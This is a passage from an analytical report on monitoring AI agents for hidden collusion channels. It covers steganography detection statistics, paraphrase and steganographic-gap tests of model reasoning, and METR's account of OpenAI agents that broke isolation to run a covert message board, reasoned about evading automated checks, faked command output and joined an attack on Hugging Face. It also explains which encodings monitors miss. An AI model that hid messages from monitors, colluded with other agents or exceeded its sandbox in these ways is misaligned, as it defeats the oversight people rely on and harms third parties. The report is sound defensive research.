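These calculations assume that a reviewer can recognise a real case in five minutes. A person reading a bid can't see a payload hidden in its choice of synonyms, so the reviewer has to run a further test or investigate the agents, and either may take much longer. According to Erbacher, nobody has validated the claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms and correctly confirmed every true one, the operator would accuse 96 honest senders along with the 49 colluding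 ones.

The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Rewriting every flagged message would alter fewer than 1% of honest messages, which may be acceptable if it preserves prices and terms. But cancelling a bid after every alarm would punish almost 200 honest bidders for each guilty one.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in detecting hackers. Responding to every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies that make the operator wait before responding. On the procurement platform, waiting would let evidence build up over several rounds, but a real ring could keep winning contracts in the meantime.

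## Searches for hidden messages in real traffic

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Measuring the actual rate requires searching messages that real senders wrote for their own purposes, and few people have tried.

### Three million photographs

*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) describes the classic attempt, in which researchers at the University of Michigan searched two million images from eBay auctions. They used Stegdetect, the program that Khalind and colleagues later tested, to pick out images that might hold a message. A network of workstations then tried to open those images with a dictionary attack, which guesses passwords from a long list. The researchers found no hidden messages.

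The search then moved to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Provos (2001) announced the results that December in *Stegdetect 0.4 released and results from USENET search available*. According to LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography*, which reproduces his account, Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of one million images, or 2%. The workstations tried 1.8 million words and phrases on the flagged images that seemed to come from two hiding programs, JSteg and JPHide, but again opened none of them.

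The password stage was essential because the number of flagged images by itself is very weak evidence of hidden messages. If 1 image in 1,000 had held a message and Stegdetect had caught them all, they would have made up 1,000 of the 20,000 alarms, and nobody could have told from the total that they were there. Finding the correct password proves that an image holds a message, because anyone can then read it.

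The search could find only some kinds of hidden data. The release notes in *OutGuess and Stegdetect downloads*, on Provos's website, list three programs that the dictionary attack could handle: JSteg-Shell, JPHide and OutGuess 0.13b. OutGuess 0.2, available on the same site since February 2001, preserves the statistics of the original image, so the frequency-based tests known at the time could not detect it. Stegdetect had only rudimentary detection for another program, F5, and could not detect data added to the end of a file until a month after the Usenet results came out. Provos (2003) also considers only JPEG images, partly because they are so common.

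The attack could also succeed only if the sender had chosen a weak password. There are 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so the chance that a list of 1.8 million entries would contain a randomly chosen one is at most 1 in 116,000. Two agents that shared a random 128-bit key would have been safe from this attack.

Arnold Reinhold objected on a cryptography mailing list that the failure to decrypt anything showed little. Provos replied that he and Honeyman were offering several explanations, including that there was no significant use of the technique. In the same thread, Peter Trei asked why anyone would hide tiny messages in eBay pictures when they could post encrypted ones to a newsgroup. An agent likewise has little reason to disguise its messages where nobody else is reading them, because disguise takes effort and reduces capacity.

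### Detectors outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter usually takes a set of innocent images, hides messages in some of them and trains a detector on the pairs. An investigator with a suspect's phone doesn't know which camera, editing software or hiding program produced the images, so cover-source mismatch is hard to avoid. *StegoAppDB* (Newman, Lin and colleagues, 2019) cites *Moving steganography and steganalysis from the laboratory into the real world* (Ker and colleagues, 2013) on this problem, and adds that researchers had evaluated hundreds of detection methods on one collection of 10,000 images from just seven cameras.

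Phone apps make the mismatch worse. Some shrink a photograph before hiding a message in it, and the shrunken version without the message exists only inside the app. An investigator has to reverse-engineer the app to make matched pairs for training a detector. Newman and colleagues did this for six apps and built a collection of more than 810,000 images from 24 phones, about 595,000 of them with hidden messages. They also varied the exposure settings, because noise in a photograph changes a detector's error rates.

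They then tested three existing detection programs on images from the standard version of F5 and from PixelKnot, an Android app that uses F5 with minor changes. Each test used 2,000 images with messages and the same 2,000 without.

| Program | Innocent images flagged | Standard F5 images flagged | PixelKnot images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegoHunt | 0% | 94.8% | 0% |
| DC3-StegDetect | 0% | 100% | 0% |
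| Provos's Stegdetect | 24.6% | 52.6% | 24.6% |

StegoHunt and DC3-StegDetect went from nearly perfect to useless. Standard F5 leaves a recognisable signature in the files it writes, and PixelKnot's developers had left it out. The two programs had probably been detecting the signature rather than the hidden data. Stegdetect flagged PixelKnot images exactly as often as innocent ones, so its alarms carried no information. (The innocent images in the second test were a fresh random selection, so it is a little surprising that the rate of 24.6% did not change at all.)

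The PixelKnot images still contained detectable signs of hidden messages. Newman and colleagues trained new detectors on 500 pairs from each combination of phone and app, and tested them on another 500. For PixelKnot, these detectors were right 97.5% to 98.3% of the time. But the test conditions helped, because the app was known in advance and the payload filled 10% of the available space. Newman and colleagues warn that short messages in real use may fill less than 3%, and that accuracy drops significantly when the app starts from a camera's raw files.

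Like the investigator, a procurement platform doesn't know which models the suppliers use or what those models would have written without a hidden message. A detector with a perfect record on known encodings may therefore have learned only to recognize a signature of those encodings.

### Looking for a code in a model's reasoning

Researchers can test a language model's written reasoning for hidden information without knowing how it is encoded. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in what is called a scratchpad. If the exact wording held extra information that helped the model reach its answer, rewording the scratchpad should remove some of that benefit.

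Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, applied this idea at Anthropic to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He collected 10,000 scratchpads in which the model had solved a maths problem correctly, and used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to paraphrase them. He then trained the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, to imitate the paraphrases. For comparison, he trained another copy on the originals.

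If the originals contained a useful code, the copy trained on them could learn to write and use it, while the copy trained on paraphrases would see only scrambled versions and should solve fewer problems. But the trained copy and the original reasoning model solved about the same share of problems at the first attempt. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in this model's maths performance.

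Two variations mostly support him. When he cut the scratchpads into chunks and paraphrased each one separately, the results were slightly worse. This could mean some hidden code had been lost, but the chunks were also less consistent in style, which might have made them harder to learn from. When he trained weaker base models, they all did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but training on originals or paraphrases made little difference.

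Roger names two drawbacks of the design. The trained copy might learn a paraphrased version of the code, and the experiment doesn't show how the model behaves on other kinds of task. The first drawback is serious if the code is carried by the content rather than the wording. In the packing problem of Schulz and colleagues, for instance, a faithful paraphrase would keep every selection the model tried, so it would also keep the code. The paraphraser also came from the same family as the model under test, so it might have preserved a code that both had learned, although Roger thought this very unlikely.

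The choice of maths may also matter, because a model that can write at any length is under little pressure to compress its reasoning into a code. A stronger test would use tasks where training had penalised long or suspicious scratchpads.

Rewording the text while the model is still reasoning would avoid retraining, but the interruption is a different confounder. Performance fell in an exploratory trial of this method, but it also fell when the model only had to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, so the interruption alone may have caused the drop.

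The test also measures only information that helps the model with its own task. An agent could encode the name of the next auction winner in the wording of every scratchpad without changing its maths score, so the result is not direct evidence about messages between colluders.

### A message board written in plain words

The largest known exchange of unsanctioned messages between agents did not depend on a code. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal software store. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. Two staff from METR,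 which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on the inquiry at OpenAI's offices for six days.

Most of the messages were English words and technical abbreviations joined by underscores, so anyone who opened the board could read them, at least word by word. In the first, an agent asked for ideas about a software bug and ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that no other part of the program used the faulty output. METR's investigators found such messages hard to follow without the surrounding context, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

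This complicates any test that compares a message's intended receiver with an outsider. The receiver may do better because it knows the job, so the test could show a gap even when there is no hidden code. Denamganaï's rewording test partly avoids this problem, because ordinary shorthand should still work after a rewording that keeps its meaning.

It is less clear what the files contained. METR identified 5,855 of them, which the agents had split across more than a million entries. It decoded 4,489, meaning that the pieces fitted together into a valid file, but inspected far fewer. Twenty-eight were in a format that the OpenSSL program uses for encrypted data, so identifying the format doesn't reveal their contents. None of METR's twelve searches of the agents' transcripts looked for a second meaning in the wording of messages. The inquiry therefore shows that agents coordinated openly, but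 not whether some of them also used a code.

METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but their reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. This fits Trei's point about eBay.

### How the board came to light

The practice began two months before the attack. CyberScoop describes a note from 12 May in which one agent asked any agent with a certain file to upload it. Within a day, other agents had found similar notes and added their own. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also dates the first such communication to May. According to CyberScoop, an internal team noticed activity on the board before July, but the practice continued.

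On 4 July, the agents put so much traffic through the software store that it stopped working. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI erased the messages by switching to a fresh copy of the store. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Agents set up a new board on 8 July.

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it publicly without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' role about ten days after the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI first told the public about the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have prompted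 a faster response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The messages were legible all along, but the decisive alarms came from an overloaded server and from Hugging Face.

METR's work shows that a search can miss most of the relevant traffic. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. From a sample of messages about the attack, OpenAI estimated that the agents in those transcripts had written only about 30% of such messages. A later set, selected by searching for the board's address, was far more complete. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to agents in its combined set of about 1,300 transcripts.

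Even then, METR had to rely on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, and the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The first search for deception missed that agents had faked the recorded output of their own commands in small tests, which a later search found in at least 96 transcripts. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out.

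### What the cases can say about base rates

An operator can estimate a base rate from alarms without checking each one, if the monitor's error rates are known. The share of cases that raise an alarm, A, is the denominator of the precision formula, πR + (1 − π)F. Solving for the base rate π gives

π = (A − F) / (R − F)

On Usenet, A was 2%. If Stegdetect caught half of all hidden messages, the implied base rate depends heavily on F.

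| Assumed FPR | Share of images with a hidden message | Images out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 0.2% | 2,100 |
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 10,300 |
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 20,400 |

Changing F by a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate from no messages to about two thousand. Borrowing a false-positive rate from another source doesn't help, because the 24.6% that Newman and colleagues measured on phone photographs would give an impossible negative base rate for Usenet. The failed dictionary attack makes the higher rows less plausible, but only to the extent that senders used weak passwords and hid their messages with programs the attack could handle.

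Newman and colleagues knew of no published study of how common steganography is in the population. Download counts are a poor substitute. PixelKnot had more than 100,000 installations, but an installation doesn't show how many messages, if any, a person sent.

The language-model cases can't fill the gap, because they aren't a random sample. Roger tested one early version of one model on one subject. People investigated the message board because it was part of a damaging attack, and a small board that caused no outage might never have been noticed. Incidents found through damage will therefore over-represent conspicuous coordination, while a search for known encodings will mostly find careless senders. Both methods will probably miss quiet, careful senders.

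The figure of 1,200 agents does not give a base rate either. With at least ten thousand agents in total, the share would be at most 12%, but the agents found the board in the same store and recruited one another, so their choices were not independent. The main board counts as a single outbreak. The test also gave the agents an unusual motive, because an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with those tasks were usually the ones who started looking for ways to cheat.

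The incident shows that the rate of unsanctioned communication is above zero, and it was probably not isolated. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. Estimating a rate from such reports would also require counting the comparable runs in which agents could have left messages but didn't.

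## What a null result shows when the encoding is unknown

A search may find no hidden messages because there were none or because the monitor could not detect them. The search by Provos and Honeyman, for example, could only have found messages that were hidden with one of a few programs and protected by a weak password. To say how much a null result lowers the estimated risk, an evaluator has to know which encodings the monitor would have caught, and how often.

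### One known encoding or any of many

Statisticians know the best way to test for a single known encoding. If p₀(x) is the probability of a text x in innocent traffic and p₁(x) is its probability under the encoding, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 states that no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

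An evaluator who suspects any of many possible encodings faces a composite hypothesis, which is a collection of alternatives. Often no test is uniformly most powerful, meaning the best at its FPR against every alternative in the collection. Suppose that 1% of innocent bids end with sentence A and another 1% end with sentence B. One encoding makes half of all bids end with A, and another makes half end with B. At an FPR of 1%, a monitor can flag every bid that ends with A, which catches 50% of bids under the first encoding but only 1% under the second. Flagging every bid that ends with B does the reverse. Flagging a random half of the bids that end with either sentence keeps the FPR at 1% and catches about 25% under either encoding. With ten such encodings, a monitor that treated them all equally would catch about 6%.

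Rose and colleagues analyse a problem of this kind, in which the unknown is which agents are colluding. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which comes to 11 groups for four agents and 1,048,555 for twenty. They describe two ways to combine the evidence. The generalised likelihood ratio uses whichever group fits the data best:

max over G of p_G(x) / p₀(x)

The averaged likelihood ratio gives each group G a weight π(G), with the weights adding up to 1:

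Σ π(G) p_G(x) / p₀(x)

The average is the best test overall if colluding groups occur with those probabilities, because the mixture is then one known alternative and the lemma applies. But the evaluator rarely knows the true probabilities. Rose and colleagues know of no uniformly most powerful test for this problem and doubt that one exists, since the best test depends on how strong the signal is and how often it appears.

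They illustrate this with two extremes, a strong signal that appears rarely and a weak one that is always present. The table below gives an example with 100 messages whose suspicion scores follow a bell curve, at a false positive rate of 1% for the whole batch.

| What the hidden payloads do | Caught by the highest score | Caught by the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one score by 5 standard deviations | 90% | 3% |
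| Raise all 100 scores by 0.4 standard deviations | 4% | 95% |

A null result from a monitor that uses the highest score is good evidence against the first kind of channel but almost no evidence against the second. The NARCBench results also varied by task. With Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split did best on the set of new tasks, while a method that measures similarity between the agents' activations perfectly separated the card games.

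Unknown encodings are harder to handle than unknown groups. An evaluator can list every group, and Rose and colleagues can assume that the colluders' scores go up whichever group is guilty. Searching a list requires only a limited amount of extra evidence. With a million groups, the likelihood ratio for any one of them has to be a million times larger to keep the overall FPR the same. That is about 14 extra nats, which a real ring would eventually supply if it kept sending messages.

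Nobody can list every encoding, and an evaluator can't calculate p₁(x) for a code that nobody has described, so neither the maximum nor the average can include it. They can't cover a known method that uses a long secret key either, because each key is a separate alternative and there are too many to calculate.

Ghanem proposes an "encoding-agnostic" detector, which looks for traces that a code might leave and doesn't need to know the code itself. It combines five signals, including unusual word frequencies, message timing, patterns of tool calls, and any statistical link between what agents write and who wins. It can detect only channels that disturb at least one of these signals. Ghanem says the hardest case is a sender that chooses among several true statements, because this leaves few such traces.

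### What silence does to belief

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier's agent hides a payload in every message. That consists of a 6% chance that the agent uses an encoding the monitor can't detect and a 4% chance that it uses one the monitor catches 49% of the time. This calculation ignores false alarms because they make almost no difference to the result.

If the monitor raises no alarm on one message, the covered encodings lose about half their weight, because they would have triggered an alarm 49% of the time. The other possibilities keep their full weight, because they would not have triggered one.

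| Clean messages | No channel | Covered encodings | Uncovered encodings | Belief in a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.0400 | 0.06 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0204 | 0.06 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.0104 | 0.06 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.0014 | 0.06 | 6.4% |
| Any larger number | 0.90 | Almost 0 | 0.06 | About 6.3% |

The last column divides the weight of both kinds of encoding by the total of all three weights. With u for the uncovered weight, c for the covered weight and n for the number of clean messages, the belief is

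(u + c × 0.51ⁿ) / (1 − c + c × 0.51ⁿ)

As n grows, the belief approaches u / (1 − c), which is 0.06 / 0.96, or 6.25%. Detecting more of the covered messages doesn't lower this floor, because it depends on the encodings that the monitor doesn't cover. If the monitor caught 95% of the covered messages, the belief would fall to 6.4% after one message and then level off at the same floor.

Covering more encodings lowers the floor. The floor would be 2.2% if a fifth of the operator's initial belief were for encodings that the monitor can't see, and 9.1% if nine-tenths were. That share is a judgement, so two operators with the same monitor and the same clean record can reasonably reach different estimates.

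A clean record also leaves the odds of a channel the monitor can't detect, compared with no channel, unchanged at 6 to 90, even after a thousand messages. It is therefore a mistake to treat a clean record as a sign of especially skilful hiding. The probability of an uncovered encoding does rise slightly, from 6% to 6.3%, but only because the monitor has ruled out the covered ones.

The calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent 49% chance of catching a covered encoding in each message. But a 49% detection rate could also mean that the monitor always catches about half of the covered encodings and never catches the rest. One clean message would then rule out the encodings it catches, and further messages would add nothing, leaving the floor at 8.2%. An evaluator can tell which is the case by testing several messages in each encoding.

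More messages can mislead the operator if the channel is weaker than expected. Rose and colleagues propose a test that runs continuously. The monitor multiplies together the evidence from each message, reports collusion if the product reaches 1/α, and reports no collusion if it falls to β. They state that this keeps the false alarm rate below α and the miss rate below β. The limit on misses holds only under an extra condition, which they mention and which weak signals may not meet.

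Suppose the target false positive rate α is 1%, the target miss rate β is 5%, and the monitor multiplies likelihood ratios that assume a payload raises each score by one standard deviation. If the payload really raises each score by 0.4 standard deviations, each message counts on average as slight evidence of innocence. The monitor then clears a sender who is hiding a payload about three times in four, rather than the intended one time in twenty.

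### Planting channels to find the limit

An evaluator can measure a monitor's coverage by planting hidden messages and counting how many it finds. Without this check, a null result can be worthless. The unprepared Qwen judge on NARCBench, for example, would have cleared 19 of the 20 games in which players were colluding.

The planted payloads should come in several sizes, because a monitor may catch large ones and miss small ones. Suppose an evaluator plants payloads of three sizes, with 60 auctions for each size, then runs the same monitor on 300 real auctions and gets no alarm.

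| Delivered payload per auction | Planted channels caught | Lowest plausible recall | Highest plausible share of real auctions with such a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4 of 60 | 2.3% | 43% |
| 3 bits | 33 of 60 | 44% | 2.3% |
| 10 bits | 60 of 60 | 95% | 1.0% |

The last column is the highest rate consistent with no alarms in 300 auctions, about 1%, divided by the lowest plausible recall. Each of these two limits has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The evaluator can report that the monitor would have caught at least 95% of channels of the planted type that carry 10 bits or more. The 300 auctions also limit how common 3-bit channels can be, even though the monitor might miss more than half of them. The auctions show very little about 1-bit channels.

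The sizes should be the number of bits the receiver can recover. If an experimenter tries to plant 10 bits but the receiver can recover only 3, recording the size as 10 will make the reported limit wrong.

The people who build the monitor should not see the planted encodings in advance. Otherwise they may tune it to those encodings without making it better at finding others. Ghanem's plan keeps the training and test encodings separate. It also includes an attacker that repeatedly revises its encoding, accepting only changes that lower the detector's score and keep the bit rate above a minimum. The attacker knows how the detector works but has no access to the innocent episodes used to set the threshold.

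Even a careful detection limit covers only encodings similar to the planted ones. Anwar and colleagues provide good evidence of this, though they were testing a defence rather than a monitor. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and hide the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in each summary. In their data, nationality alone determined whether the bank accepted the loan, and a decoder predicted that decision from the summary. With each of the six encodings they planted, the decoder was right every time until another model paraphrased the summaries.

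| How the summary carries the nationality | Decoder accuracy after light paraphrasing | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| The word "employment" or the word "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary, or one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

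An evaluator who had tested only the active/passive encoding would have concluded that light paraphrasing destroys hidden messages. The other five encodings survived it with at least 84% accuracy. All six carry the same single fact, so a limit stated only in bits would have been wrong for five of them. Even the 38% accuracy does not clearly prove that heavy paraphrasing removed the message, because a receiver that reversed its answers would have been right 62% of the time.

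These results weaken Roger's null result on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anwar and colleagues adapted the light paraphraser from his instructions. Heavy paraphrasing altered the content of about 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for the light version, and in one case it changed annual expenses to monthly ones. A drop in performance after heavy paraphrasing could therefore come from altered facts rather than the removal of a hidden code.

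Roger's null result is still some evidence against a hidden encoding. Anwar and colleagues point out that they taught their encodings directly, and codes that emerge in training may be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave more room for slanting the facts than maths solutions do, although the choice of which method to try first in maths could still carry a message.

### Measuring effects instead of text

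The main alternative is to look at a message's effects. Anwar and colleagues compare how much a message helps the suspected receiver with how much it helps a similar model that lacks the code, and call the difference the steganographic gap.

The evaluator first chooses a task, such as predicting which supplier will win the next round. U is the best average score that a model can reach on that task. The gain from a message Z is the score with the message minus the score without it, for the suspected receiver and for a trusted comparison model:

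I_receiver = U_receiver(with Z) − U_receiver(without Z)

I_comparison = U_comparison(with Z) − U_comparison(without Z)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = I_receiver − I_comparison

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which has a maximum of 1:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_comparison / I_receiver

Suppose that reading a bid raises the receiver's accuracy from 25% to 85%, and the comparison model's from 25% to 40%. The gains are 60 and 15 percentage points, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing that by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means three-quarters of the useful information in the bid was available only to the receiver. The evaluator can calculate this without the code or a sample of innocent text, even if the scheme is perfectly secure.

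Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips while writing codewords for heads and tails. One model used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, and its own written reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 points. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the comparison model had learned no codewords, 0.29 when it had learned only "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero when it was a copy that knew all four words. The code worked equally well every time, so whether the evaluator found a large gap or a null result depended on the choice of comparison model.

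This makes the comparison model hard to choose. A model closely related to the receiver matches its skill well but may also be able to decode the messages. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Comparison models based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, which suggests that the GPT-4.1 models could partly decode the cipher.

A comparison model whose skills differ from the receiver's can cause errors in both directions. A weaker model may fail to use readable information, which creates a gap even when there is no code. It may also gain more than the receiver from plain reasoning, because it had more to learn, which can cancel out a real gap. When Anwar and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on readable solutions, the gap was negative.

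Unfamiliar style can have a similar effect. The steganographic gap was positive for all six encodings in the loan summaries, ranging from 27 to 52 percentage points, even for those that paraphrasing could not remove. But the largest gap, for the capital and lower-case headings, was partly an artefact, because the comparison model had never seen summaries in that style and was right only 48% of the time. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points. The test was also easier than a real investigation, because the experimenters knew that a code existed and which decision it affected.

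### A loan experiment with no gap

Anwar and colleagues also ran a version in which training rewarded the model for using nationality but penalised mentioning it. The model learned to pass nationality through the tone of its summaries, writing negatively about English applicants, whom the bank always rejected, and positively about Welsh ones. It predicted about 90% of decisions correctly, while the income rule alone would have predicted about 70%.

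The gap test found no hidden code. The trained model and an untrained comparison model each predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, and the comparison model gained more from the summary. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was a public signal that any capable reader could use, so it was not steganography by their definition. That is the right answer to a question about private codes, but an operator who wanted to know whether nationality was influencing the decisions would still need to hear about the tone.

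The summaries did not help either model name the applicant's nationality, and the two models were right only 44% and 46% of the time. Anwar and colleagues infer that the summaries did not contain nationality in a form that either model could decode. But nationality determined the decision, so a model that predicted 88% of decisions correctly could have named the nationality about as often by answering "Welsh" whenever it predicted an acceptance. The summaries did contain the information, but the models did not connect it to the question. An evaluator who had used only the nationality task would have reported a misleading null result.

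The result also applies only to that stage of training. In the original experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues, the model began with a public signal and moved to a private code after much more training.

### Regret as a measure of collusion

*Colosseum* uses regret to measure whether a group of agents did suspiciously well. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have obtained by changing only its own action, minus the reward it received. Nakamura and colleagues define coalition advantage as the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. If two suspects each have a regret of 1 and the other agents have an average regret of 4, the coalition advantage is 3.

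They also measure overall regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and the actual one. The two measures can give different results. In a simulated hospital system, the experimenters told some agents to increase their own rewards while leaving the total unchanged. When the group included the agent that controlled shared supplies, the coalition usually had a positive advantage, but overall regret stayed at the level of honest runs, so someone monitoring total performance would have found nothing.

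However, Nakamura and colleagues can calculate coalition advantage only if they know who is in the coalition. An evaluator who doesn't know would have to test every possible group, which is the composite problem again. The calculation also requires a known objective and immediate rewards. A procurement platform doesn't know its suppliers' costs, so it can't calculate what each supplier's best bid would have been. And a positive advantage doesn't show that a hidden message caused it. Nakamura and colleagues' secret channel gave the pair more room to communicate as well as secrecy, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

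### When a missing effect means little

Ghanem expects regret to be weak evidence when a low-rate channel leaves outcomes largely unchanged. Anwar and colleagues point out that how the bits are used matters more than how many there are, since a single bit that names the winner can have a large effect and a long, irrelevant message can have none.

The effect must also show up on the task the evaluator chose. In one test, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in solutions to maths and multiple-choice questions but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero for predicting the answer but rose sharply for noticing whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An evaluator who used only the first task would have missed the scrambling. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats, but the set will still leave out any threat that nobody thought of.

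The method also requires that the evaluator can show the same message to both models, observe their responses in a safe setting, and see the effect before the test ends. If a supplier's agent stores a hidden instruction for next month's auction, a test run today will show no gap between the models.

A receiver might also pretend not to understand. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a comparison model whose identity it doesn't know. That argument is weaker if the message also has an ordinary meaning, because a receiver that used only that meaning would perform about as well as a comparison model of similar skill, without knowing which model it was.

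### The case for taking nulls seriously

Repeated null results from monitors with high recall help an operator decide whether the remaining risk justifies further action, even if some encodings haven't been excluded. No amount of testing could exclude every encoding, so requiring that would mean giving the same verdict on a monitor that had passed every test and one that had passed none.

Testing can also lower the 60% share for uncovered encodings. Suppose that people who did not help build the monitor invent 20 encodings, and the monitor detects all of them. With 95% confidence, it would miss at most 14% of the encodings that such people would invent. If real colluders choose encodings in the same way, the uncovered part of the operator's initial 10% belief falls from 6 percentage points to at most 1.4. A long clean record would then lower the belief to about 1.5% instead of 6.3%. If the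 monitor detected all of 59 such encodings, the figure would be about 0.6%.

The weak point is the assumption that colluders pick an encoding at random from the ones testers thought of. An agent that knows about the monitor won't do that. Ghanem's adaptive attacker is a better stand-in for such an agent. The evaluator could also use the models that the platform runs as agents to invent the encodings, and repeat the test whenever a new model arrives.

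Evidence about an agent's abilities can also lower the uncovered share. An agent that only writes text can't carry out a scheme with no divergence, so an operator can reasonably give such schemes little weight for most agents. The operator should give them more weight for an agent that can run its own code or a second model.

Text monitors and effect tests are most useful together because they tend to miss different channels. If an effect test that would catch 70% of working channels, whatever their encoding, also finds nothing, the uncovered 6 percentage points shrink to 1.8 and the floor falls from 6.3% to about 2%. Repeating the same effect test won't lower the floor much further if the remaining channels act only after the test ends.
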